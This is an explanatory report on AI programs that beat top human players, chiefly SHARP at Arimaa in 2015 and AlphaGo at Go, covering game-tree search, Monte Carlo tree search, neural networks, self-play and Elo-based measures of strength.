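# AI systems against top players in Arimaa, Go, six-player poker and StarCraft II, 2015–2019, and what they show about progress in strategic reasoning

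## Why games are used to measure AI, and the ideas needed to follow them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games as test problems since the early days of electronic computers. Between 2015 and 2019, programs beat or matched leading human players in four games that many people had thought hard for machines. In 2015 SHARP won at Arimaa, a board game designed to be difficult for computers. AlphaGo won at Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory with stones, in matches from 2015 to 2017. In 2019 Pluribus won at six-player poker, and AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. People have since argued about whether these advances came faster than expected and how much planning or strategic reasoning they required. Both arguments depend on how the programs choose their moves and how their strength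 is measured.

### What makes a game a useful test

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the classic case for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949. He argued that chess has sharply defined moves and a sharply defined goal, is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and suits a digital machine because its squares and turns are separate. People also generally believed that skilful chess required "thinking", so a strong chess machine would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by the word. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) also appealed to clear goals when it introduced a platform on which AI models play one another, arguing that a win or loss gives an unambiguous signal.

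Established games also have human experts to compare a program against. Chess and Go have rankings, professional players and long tournament records, which together give a finer scale of skill than most other activities have. A program's makers can use that scale to find out whether it plays like an average amateur or better than anyone alive.

The modern search for harder games began with chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games, with a draw counting as half a point. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions, and the machine examined 200 million positions a second. Wu, who programmed SHARP, writes in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that the computer engineer Omar Syed invented Arimaa in 2002 to be a game in which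 such speed would not be enough. Go was already available as a harder test, because it was the classic board game at which computers were still weakest.

### The game tree

A game tree contains all the positions that can follow from the current one, branching at each move. Search means looking ahead through this tree before choosing a move. The standard rule for choosing is minimax, which a two-move game can illustrate.

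Suppose White must play A or B, Black then replies, and the game ends. After A, Black can pick a reply that leaves White with 10 points or one that leaves White with 2. After B, Black's replies leave White with 5 points or 4. White works backwards from these replies. Black wants White's score to be low, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. White should therefore play B, even though only A could lead to 10 points. Minimax takes the minimum score wherever the opponent chooses and the maximum wherever the player does. The result is the best score the player can guarantee.

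In principle this settles any game like chess or Go, but in practice the tree is far too big. Its size depends mostly on the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on AlphaGo, gives a branching factor of about 35 for chess and 250 for Go, and game lengths of about 80 and 150 moves. Multiplying out gives a number of possible games with 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go. These estimates are rough, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) gives Go a branching factor of only about 180.

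Arimaa has far more legal moves per turn, because a player can take up to four steps in each one. Haskin (2006), in *A Look at the Arimaa Branching Factor*, counted the legal moves in some 23,000 online games and found an average of 17,281 per turn. The table applies these figures to a machine that examines 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, and checks every line of play without shortcuts.

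| Game | Average legal moves | Lines after two moves by each side | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 1.5 million | under 0.01 seconds |
| Go | 250 | 3.9 billion | about 20 seconds |
| Arimaa | 17,281 | 89 million billion | about 14 years |

Wu points out that a high branching factor makes looking ahead harder for people as well as programs. It favours people only if they have some other way to find good moves that the program lacks.

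Since no program can reach the end of the tree, it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule or network that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. A crude one for chess adds up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. Deep Blue used a much richer one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, aimed to include every consideration found in chess books and terms for every known weakness of computer players, as he explained in his slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Chess programs also save time by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move, a technique called alpha-beta search.

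The second game of the 1997 match shows both the power of this approach and its limits. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, describes a bishop move that Kasparov thought only the world's top players could find. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move, and everything that justified it lay within the depth of its search. Later in the game, the machine gave Kasparov a chance to draw by endless checks, because that line ran a few moves beyond its search depth. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

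### Searching by sampling

Chess programs could rely on hand-written evaluation functions, but researchers doubted that anyone could write a good one for Go. From 2006 they turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which in its basic form needs only the rules of the game. The program moves down its stored tree of positions, favouring moves that have done well but sometimes trying neglected ones. It then adds a new position, plays the game out from there with random or roughly sensible moves, and records the result at every position on the path. It repeats this cycle thousands of times if it can.

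The small example above shows why this works better than plain averaging. If Black's replies are random, A earns White an average of 6 points and B only 4.5, so A looks better at first. But the program also tracks which replies work best for Black. One reply to A holds White to 2 points, so the program tries it more and more often, and A's average falls towards 2. B's average settles near 4, and the program switches to B. Silver and colleagues note that with enough samples the estimates converge on the minimax answer. A real program has to stop long before that, so the quality of its choice depends on which lines it sampled. AlphaGo used neural networks to choose those lines better.

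### Hidden information and more than two players

Chess, Go and Arimaa are games of perfect information, in which every player knows the whole state of the game and everything that has happened in it. Poker and StarCraft II are games of imperfect information. A poker player cannot see the opponents' cards, and a StarCraft player cannot see the parts of the map where they have no units. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google's platform was adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to chess, on the grounds that real decisions rarely come with perfect information.

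Minimax assumes that the player knows the current position, but a poker player cannot see the opponents' cards. The value of a bet also depends on what opponents infer from it. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold, so a good player must sometimes bet with weak ones, and do so unpredictably.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game with this property. It is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Say a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If both players choose each option a third of the time, neither can do better by changing, because rock, paper and scissors all average zero points. A set of strategies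 from which no player gains by changing strategy alone is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

In a two-player zero-sum game with a fair starting position, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. But that player may win less than one who exploits the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages zero even against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every round.

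With three or more players, even the defensive guarantee no longer holds. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone whose choice differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 1 point a round on average, despite playing the same equilibrium strategy as before. This is why six-player poker posed a different problem from the two-player game, and why a program for it has to be judged by its results against opponents.

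### Learning from games

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a board position, and produces an answer. Training gradually changes the numbers to improve the answers. AlphaGo had a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, and a value network, which estimates the probability of winning from a position. A value network is therefore an evaluation function learned through training, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation function came largely from people who knew chess.

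A network can learn by copying expert moves from records of human games, but this teaches it what experts usually play, which is not quite the same as what wins. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. Training made every move the program had chosen a little more probable after a win and a little less probable after a loss. Good moves in lost games therefore became less probable too, and it takes a huge number of games for such errors to average out.

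In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent near its own level and never runs out of games. But it can cycle through strategies without getting stronger. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that trains only against its latest version may learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. Silver and colleagues drew AlphaGo's training opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions so that it would not adapt too closely to its current version.

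### Measuring strength

Most comparisons of players, human or machine, use the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings, *d*, predicts the stronger player's average score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 200-point rating gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. A 400-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

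The formula is fairly accurate. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong players. The largest error came from ignoring the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. Weaker players also did slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts, while weaker computer programs did worse than predicted against much stronger programs.

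A rating is only meaningful within the group of players who earned their ratings against one another. If programs play only other programs, their ratings measure only how strong they are relative to each other. Comparing those ratings with human ratings requires enough games between programs and humans.

### What "superhuman" can mean

A reasonable definition of "superhuman" is reliably stronger than the best human players under stated conditions. People also use the word more loosely, for at least three achievements: winning one match against a top player, being stronger on average than the best players, and having no weakness that people can find and exploit. Deep Blue achieved the first, but its match win is little evidence of the other two.

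Six games are very few for judging which player is stronger. By Berg's figures, two equally strong grandmasters draw about half their games. At that rate, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match by luck alone. Kasparov lost the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue in 19 moves, after a well-known mistake in the opening. Schaeffer and Plaat admired the machine but denied that the result showed it was better than the best human. They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other leading grandmasters.

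Ratings measure average strength, but the date when chess programs surpassed the best humans by that standard is unsettled. The research group AI Impacts has published two different dates. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman play to the 1997 match. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates it to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Ratings are better evidence of average strength than a match, but these two are not directly comparable because the Swedish list ranks programs by their games against other programs, so the numbers come from different groups of players.

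A program can be stronger on average than anyone and still have a flaw that a patient opponent can exploit repeatedly. Hsu saw this in Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, which played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches. In a long match, human grandmasters study a computer's mistakes and steer the game towards positions where it makes them. Kasparov did this against Deep Blue in 1996, when he lost the first game, then won three of the next five and drew the other two. After losing to it in 1997, he asked for ten more games, and for the records of ten games the machine had played against a neutral opponent, so that he could look for weaknesses. IBM retired Deep Blue, and nobody found out whether it had weaknesses he could have exploited.

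## Arimaa: how SHARP won the 2015 challenge

Omar Syed wanted a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set and a small child could learn, but that computers would play badly. He named it Arimaa after his young son Aamir, spelling the name backwards and adding an "a" at the front.

### The rules, and why they are hard for computers

Two players, Gold and Silver, each have sixteen pieces on an eight-by-eight board. From strongest to weakest, these are an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Before play begins, each player can arrange their pieces in any of about 65 million ways on the two rows nearest them, so a program cannot rely on stored openings as chess programs do.

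On each turn a player takes up to four steps, with one piece or several. A step moves a piece to an empty square in front of it, behind it or beside it, though rabbits cannot go backwards. A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. It also freezes a weaker enemy piece next to it, which then cannot move unless it has a friendly piece beside it. Four squares are traps, and any piece on a trap disappears unless a friendly piece stands next to it. Suppose a silver rabbit is on a trap and a silver dog is its only defender. If the gold elephant pushes the dog away, Silver loses the rabbit.

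Wu identifies two obstacles for programs. One is the number of legal moves, which averages about 17,000 a turn. People cope with this better than computers because pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly. People can plan several turns ahead, remember their judgement of one corner of the board while they think about another, and picture what a good move would look like.

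The other obstacle is that much of the game is gradual manoeuvring. No piece can push the elephant, and it can defend any trap, so the two elephants often hold each other in a deadlock. An average game has about eight captures, compared with 17 in chess. For long stretches, a program that mostly counts pieces therefore has little evidence of who is ahead, while an experienced player can see who is slowly gaining an advantage.

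### Eleven years of human wins

Syed offered $10,000 to whoever wrote a program that could beat strong human players before 2020. The original terms, on the official Arimaa site, required the program to run on a standard computer costing no more than about $1,000, because Syed expected hardware to keep improving anyway and wanted to reward better software. Nobody could alter the program by hand during the match, but the human player could study the earlier games between rounds. A winner also had to publish a paper on how the program worked, which is why SHARP's methods are known in detail.

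In each of the first two matches, the program played eight games against one person. From 2006 the program had to beat three defenders, playing at least three games against each. The site's Arimaa Challenge page lists every result.

| Year | Program | Games won by humans | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bomb | 8 | 0 |
| 2005 | Bomb | 7 | 1 |
| 2006 | Bomb | 8 | 1 |
| 2007 | Bomb | 8 | 1 |
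| 2008 | Bomb | 9 | 0 |
| 2009 | Clueless | 7 | 2 |
| 2010 | Marwin | 6 | 3 |
| 2011 | Marwin | 8 | 1 |
| 2012 | Briareus | 6 | 3 |
| 2013 | Marwin | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | Ziltoid | 7 | 2 |
| 2015 | SHARP | 2 | 7 |

Syed played the first match himself and won every game. In a press release carried by Emediawire, he called himself "an average strategic game player". Humans won 82 of 97 games over the eleven years to 2014, even though the human defenders sometimes started with a piece missing. In 2007 Karl Juhnke beat Bomb three times after giving up first a dog, then a horse and then a camel. Four of the programs' 15 wins came in these handicap games.

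Humans also kept winning partly because few people were working on the problem. Bomb's programmer, David Fotland, recalls that it won the first five computer championships and lost to the humans each time (Fotland, 2015). According to Wu, Fotland had stopped developing Bomb after 2005, so for three years no other programmer could beat a program that was no longer being improved. Competition increased from 2009. Two researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search that year without much success, and every champion was built like a chess program.

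### Alpha-beta search and the order of moves

SHARP was also built like a chess program and used alpha-beta search. The two-move game from the previous section shows how this method skips lines of play without changing the answer. After A, Black can leave White with 10 points or 2, and after B with 5 or 4. Suppose the program examines B first and finds that B guarantees White 4 points. If the first reply it examines after A leaves White with 2, it can skip the other reply, because A is worth at most 2 whatever that reply leads to.

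In a longer game, each skipped reply would have started a whole branch of the tree. As it searches, the program tracks alpha, the score that the player to move can already be sure of, and beta, the score above which the opponent would avoid the position. It abandons a position as soon as the score reaches beta.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had examined the reply worth 10 points first, it would have needed to check the other one too. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines only about twice the square root of the full number of lines. For two moves by each side in Arimaa, that would cut the search from about 14 years to about three seconds on a machine as fast as Deep Blue. Perfect ordering is impossible because it would require knowing the best moves already, but a good guess at the order achieves part of the saving. Most of SHARP's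 advances in search were better ways of guessing the order.

One standard technique is to remember "killer moves". When a move refutes one line, the program tries it early in similar lines, because a strong threat often works whatever the opponent has just done elsewhere on the board. Wu found that this alone made the search tens or hundreds of times faster.

### Learning which moves experts choose

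In 2011 Wu trained a statistical model to predict the moves of expert players. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which describes contests between two competitors. Each competitor *i* has a strength γ*ᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

A competitor of strength 4 therefore beats one of strength 1 four times in five. Wu treated every position in an expert game as a contest among all the legal moves, which the expert's move had won. Each move is a team of features, such as "captures a horse" or "moves a silver horse to d4", and the strength of the team is the product of the strengths of its features. The probability that an expert plays a given move is its strength divided by the total strength of all the legal moves:

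P(move *j*) = γ(move *j*) / [γ(move 1) + γ(move 2) + … + γ(move *n*)]

Here is an example with three candidate moves and invented strengths.

| Move | Features and their strengths | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | captures a horse (8), leaves a trap badly defended (0.5) | 4 | 40% |
| Y | rescues a threatened piece (2.5), brings the elephant to the centre (2) | 5 | 50% |
| Z | advances a rabbit (0.8), blocks an enemy dog (1.25) | 1 | 10% |

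The program would examine Y first, then X, then Z. Training sets the strengths to make the moves experts played as probable as possible. If experts kept choosing moves like X over moves like Y, training would raise the strength for capturing a horse or reduce the penalty for the weak trap.

The real model had several thousand features and was trained on several thousand games between strong players. Wu tested it on 21,000 positions that were not in its training data, with an average of 16,567 legal moves in each. The model was a poor player on its own, as its first choice matched the expert's move only 15% of the time, but it was excellent at narrowing down the moves to consider. The expert's move ranked in the top 1%, or about 166 moves, in 81% of positions, and in the top 20% in 99.2% of positions.

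SHARP used the filter to decide how far to look ahead. It searched moves outside roughly the top 10% one step less deeply than the rest, and moves outside the top 20% two steps less deeply. Ranking all the moves took about a tenth of a second, which was fast enough for the position on the board but too slow for the huge number of positions the program reached as it looked ahead.

### Finding critical moves deeper in the tree

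The model was slow because it had to generate every legal move before it could score any of them. Wu solved this in time for 2015 with tactical move generators, which directly produce the moves most likely to matter. One finds ways to push or pull an enemy piece beside a trap. Others find moves that add defenders to a weak trap, rescue threatened pieces, freeze important enemy pieces or bring the elephant to a useful square.

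Wu again used expert games as a guide, looking for urgent moves that the generators had missed. He did not try to reproduce every expert move, because many good moves in Arimaa are quiet ones with dozens of alternatives that are about as good, and including them all would have made the list far too long. SHARP compared the expert's move with the best move from the generators, using a quick search five steps deep. A large difference meant that the generators had missed something urgent. Wu examined these positions by hand, wrote a generator for the missing kind of move, trimmed it until it produced few useless moves, and repeated the process.

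The finished generators produced about 500 moves in a typical position, or about 3% of the legal moves, but captured about 97% of the difference in evaluation between the expert's move and passing. An expert's move was worth about two rabbits more than passing, and SHARP lost an average of 0.06 of a rabbit per move by considering only the generated moves. These figures rely on SHARP's own evaluation function. If it undervalued a good expert move that the generators left out, the comparison would not count that move as missing.

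Another improvement concerned the unit of search. A program can treat a whole turn as one move, which gives it more than 10,000 options, or treat each step as a move, which gives it about 30. Most Arimaa programmers preferred single steps because long lists take time to generate and sort. But searching by steps is inefficient when a promising turn starts with an otherwise unpromising step. Suppose a four-step elephant march looks strong, but no other good turn begins with the same step. If the march fails, the program must still search all the other turns that begin that way before trying anything else.

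From 2014, SHARP mixed the two, so its list of moves at each position could include a complete four-step march, a two-step push and a single step. It could then test a promising turn and drop it without searching similar turns. This made searches nine steps deep about 20% faster and sped up deeper ones by much more.

Together, the generators and the mixed list made a technique called late move reduction practical. The program searches moves near the end of its list to a smaller depth, then searches a move again at full depth if it turns out better than expected. Strong chess programs relied on this, but Wu knew of nobody who had made it work well in Arimaa, where programs could not order moves well enough to do it safely. In SHARP, each step outside the promising group reduced the search depth by one extra step, so a turn made up entirely of such steps could be searched four steps less deeply,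 which is a full turn.

### Judging a position

The search still had to stop somewhere and estimate who was ahead. If it stopped in the middle of a fight, it could rate a useless threat as a winning one because the opponent had not yet had a turn to answer. SHARP therefore searched up to three more turns in unsettled positions, mainly considering captures, threats and defences. It also had several thousand lines of code to check directly whether a rabbit could reach the far side within four steps.

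Wu wrote the evaluation function by hand. It had thousands of lines of code and hundreds of adjustable numbers, and it mostly added up separate scores for pieces, control of the traps, threats and advanced rabbits. Even scoring the pieces was complicated, because a piece's value depends on what the opponent has left. For example, a horse is worth more after the enemy loses its camel, because only the elephant can then push or pull the horse.

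Two new terms helped with the slow manoeuvring that had always favoured people. One rewarded "piece alignment", or keeping each piece close to the enemy pieces it can beat most efficiently, such as a camel near the enemy horses. Good players had long known this mattered, but SHARP had handled it badly. The other term penalised having too many strong pieces on one side of the board.

A third addition dealt with a trick that people used against programs. A losing player would sacrifice several pieces to rush a rabbit towards the far side. The program would take the pieces, because its score for material went up, and then lose the race. SHARP now estimated the chance that each side would win quickly through such an attack. If *g* is Gold's chance, *s* is Silver's, and *p* is Gold's chance in a longer game, then

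Gold's overall chance = *g* + *p*(1 − *g* − *s*)

Suppose Gold can capture a piece and raise *p* to 0.9, but Silver then has a 30% chance of breaking through. If Gold has no quick attack of its own, its overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A careful move that leaves *p* at 0.8 but cuts Silver's chance of breaking through to 5% gives Gold 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The careful move is better, though a simple count of pieces would favour the capture.

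### How much each change added

Wu tested nearly every change by having the new version play at least several hundred fast games against older ones. The table lists the Elo gains he measured.

| Change | Gain in self-play |
|---|---|
| Tactical move generators | 80 |
| Piece alignment | nearly 80 |
| Penalty for crowding strong pieces | about 35 |
| Allowing for sudden attacks | about 15 |

An 80-point gain means winning about 61% of games against the version without the change. Wu described both 80-point gains as among the largest from any single change in years. The four gains add up to about 210 points, roughly half of the 400 that SHARP gained between the 2014 and 2015 competitions. Faster code and many small refinements also contributed. Wu told Harvard SEAS, the engineering school at his former university, that one of that year's experiments had brought a huge improvement by luck.

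Self-play can exaggerate progress because a new version may be especially good at exploiting its predecessors' mistakes. SHARP's public ratings on the Arimaa site suggest that this happened. Before the 2014 competition, Wu measured a gain of about 200 points in self-play, but the program's public rating at two minutes a move was only 55 points above its 2012 level. The next year, the two measures agreed much better. The public rating rose 315 points, from 2172 to 2487, compared with about 400 in self-play. Differences in playing speed may explain part of the gap, but the 2015 improvement was clearly real.

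### How strong SHARP was

In early 2015 SHARP won 18 games in a row against other programs, taking both the computer championship and a preliminary blitz tournament. A year earlier, it had only broken even against its two main rivals. Z and Marwin finished second and third in the championship, according to the official Arimaa results. SHARP then won 28 of 30 screening games against people, a better record than the other finalist's. Wu does not give ratings for those opponents, so the screening provides little evidence of how SHARP would fare against the very best.

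The challenge was a much harder test. Of the three defenders, Mathew Brown won the human world championship that year and Jean Daligault finished third, according to the Arimaa championship page. The other defender, Lev Ruchka, was then ranked thirteenth. SHARP won its first two games against each of them, which settled the challenge on 18 April with three games left to play. Brown and Daligault each won their last game, and SHARP finished with seven wins and two losses.

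Competitive Arimaa has no draws, so if SHARP and the defenders had been equally strong, SHARP would still have won at least seven of the nine games about 9% of the time by luck. Its score is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 40% to 97% (95% confidence interval). But the format was demanding, since even a program 200 Elo points stronger than all three defenders would have had only a 62% chance of winning all three short matches.

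Wu thought the win had probably needed some luck, and he judged SHARP to be at least close to the top players' level, if not already stronger. He wrote that there was "a small way to go" before a program was "unambiguously dominant" over them, and named the opening as a particular weakness. Yet he ended the same paper by adding Arimaa to the list of games in which computers are the strongest players.

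The organisers treated the question as settled. Syed (2015) described the prize as being for defeating the top human player and wrote that SHARP had won it. In May 2015 he announced that he would step down as leader of the Arimaa community, and one commentator asked whether the game still had a reason to exist.

The evidence fits Wu's caution better. SHARP was probably stronger on average than the best players at tournament speed, and it ran on an ordinary computer, which makes the result more impressive than a win on special hardware. But nine games are too few to show that it was reliably stronger, and the defenders had little time to look for weaknesses. Calling SHARP "superhuman" in 2015 is a reasonable best guess about its average strength, but nobody had shown that people could not learn to beat it.

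### Arimaa since 2015

In July 2015 SHARP, with some human help, began a game against "the Mob", a team that included many of the top players. Each side had a week for every move. Wu thought the Mob would probably be the favourite at that pace, even though SHARP had just beaten the world champion. Going from two minutes to a week per move gives a program about 5,000 times as long to search, but an alpha-beta search with no other shortcuts would reach less than two turns deeper, even with perfect move ordering. SHARP's shortcuts would have let it search deeper than that, while the Mob's players could use the week to pool ideas and check one another's plans.

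The computer championship and the official matches between programs and people ended after 2015. The human championship has continued, and Brown won his ninth title in 2026. Wu moved on to Go and wrote the program KataGo.

Neural networks have not had the same impact on Arimaa as on Go. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Syed then offered another $10,000 for an Arimaa program that learned in the same way and could beat SHARP in a ten-game match. Nobody has won the prize, but so few people work on the game, and the prize is so small, that this is more a sign of low interest than evidence that the method would fail.

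## Go: how AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone or a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets extra points. White got 7.5 points in AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and the half point ruled out draws.

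### Why the methods of chess failed

Arimaa has a far higher branching factor than Go, yet SHARP beat top Arimaa players using a chess program's search method. Go's branching factor, about seven times that of chess, therefore cannot be the main reason chess methods failed in Go.

The bigger problem was evaluating positions. Chess programs and SHARP could start by counting pieces. In Go all stones are identical, and a player can be far ahead without having captured anything. A position's value depends on which groups will survive and which empty areas will become territory, and a stone on the other side of the board can affect both. In a "ladder", for example, one player chases a group diagonally across the board and captures it at the edge, unless the group reaches a friendly stone on the way.

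Nobody managed to write rules that evaluated Go positions well. Silver and colleagues note that alpha-beta search had produced superhuman programs in chess, checkers and Othello but had not been effective in Go. Poor evaluation hurts alpha-beta badly because the algorithm passes a single score back up the search tree, so one misjudged position can decide the move.

Monte Carlo tree search avoided having to judge Go positions directly by playing many games out to the end and averaging the results, so each bad estimate mattered less. By 2015 the best programs of this kind played like strong amateurs, but they had beaten top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. AlphaGo kept the search and added neural networks to choose moves and judge positions.

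### A network that predicts human moves

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, started with 160,000 games played on the online Go server KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top amateur grades there. The games contained 29.4 million positions. The team kept a million for testing and used the rest to train a policy network to assign higher probabilities to the moves people had played. Wu had trained his Arimaa program on human moves in the same way, but with features he had mostly chosen himself.

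The policy network processes the board much like a picture. Its first layer detects patterns in five-by-five patches of the board, and each later layer combines neighbouring patterns from the previous one. After 13 layers, the network can use information from across the board to give every legal move a probability.

The network still had some help from people who knew Go. Besides the position of the stones, its input included how recently each stone had been placed, how many empty points were next to each group, and whether a ladder would work. In one comparison, the network predicted the human move with 47.6% accuracy from the position alone. Adding the recent moves raised this to 54.7%, and adding all the other information raised it only to 55.4%. But without that other information, AlphaGo won only 34% of its games against the normal version, so a small gain in accuracy could make a large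 difference to its play.

The best accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group. This result came from a larger network than the one AlphaGo used in its matches. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took more than ten times as long. In AlphaGo's search, it won only 5% of games against the faster network, because the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

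### Improvement through self-play

A network that copies people also copies their mistakes. The team therefore made a second policy network, starting from the first, and trained it by reinforcement learning in about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions. This took one day. After each game, training changed the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, in proportion to

*z* × ∂ log *p*(move) / ∂(weights)

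where *p*(move) is the probability the network had given to the move it played, and *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without the *z*, this is the formula for learning from human games. With it, a loss reverses the direction of the change.

The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 lines of play for each move. The network drew each move from its own probabilities without looking ahead. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

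### A network that judges positions

DeepMind trained its value network to predict the result of a game from a given position when the improved policy network played both sides. Ideally, the network would estimate who would win if both sides played perfectly, but as Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, there is no direct way to get data for that.

The team first tried training the network on complete human games, and it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a 200-move game that Black wins adds about 200 similar positions labelled "Black won" to the data. The network can then predict the winner by matching a position to a game in the training data, which doesn't help in a new game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

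DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each. The original policy network played the opening moves of each game, up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one completely random legal move to add variety, and the improved network played both sides to the end. Each training example paired the position just after the random move with the final result. The value network then had an error of 0.226 on its training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorizing its training data.

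The value network gave Go programs the evaluation function they had lacked. A single estimate from it was nearly as accurate as having the improved policy network play out many games from the position, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo also kept the older method of playing games out, known as rollouts. A very simple program chose the moves from small local patterns. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

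### How the search chose what to examine

Each simulation in AlphaGo's search moved down the stored tree, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Σ*N* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant, which the team set to 5. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that people would be likely to play but the search has not yet tried much.

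Suppose there are only two moves, with the following invented numbers.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.05 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

People play A far more often than B, and its results so far are better. But the search has tried A 80 times and B only three times, so B has the larger bonus and the next simulation goes there. If two more tries leave B's average at 0.45, its total falls to about 0.83 and the search returns to A. If they raise its average to 0.60, B stays ahead and the search keeps trying it. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy network favors and keeps examining those that produce good results.

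When a simulation reaches the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of the position, one from the value network and one from a rollout. If the network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the position scores −0.3. When its time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The move with the highest average would be riskier, since a move with few tries can have a high average by luck.

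The search worked better with the original policy network, which had learned from people, than with the stronger one that had improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a wide range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. A wider range gives the search more good candidates to compare. The stronger network was still better for training the value network.

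### Which parts mattered

The team tested AlphaGo with different parts removed, giving each version five seconds a move on the same hardware. Versions without the policy network used a much simpler pattern-based model to suggest moves.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
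| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, had a rating of 1929 on this scale. Removing the value network, the most novel part, lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, less than removing the rollouts (713) or the policy network (813). But the version with the value network and no rollouts still beat every earlier program, which showed that Go programs no longer had to play games out to judge a position.

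AlphaGo's two ways of judging positions, the value network and rollouts, worked best together, probably because they make different mistakes. The value network estimates the result of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak players.

These comparisons understate the importance of the policy networks, because the value network learned from games the policy networks played. They also show how much AlphaGo depended on search. The policy network alone was weaker than Crazy Stone and almost 1,400 points weaker than the full program.

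Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and largely agrees. Researchers already knew how to train networks on human moves, improve them by trial and error, and search by sampling. AlphaGo's achievement was to combine these methods on a very large scale with careful engineering. This fits the test results, in which no version missing a part came close to the full program.

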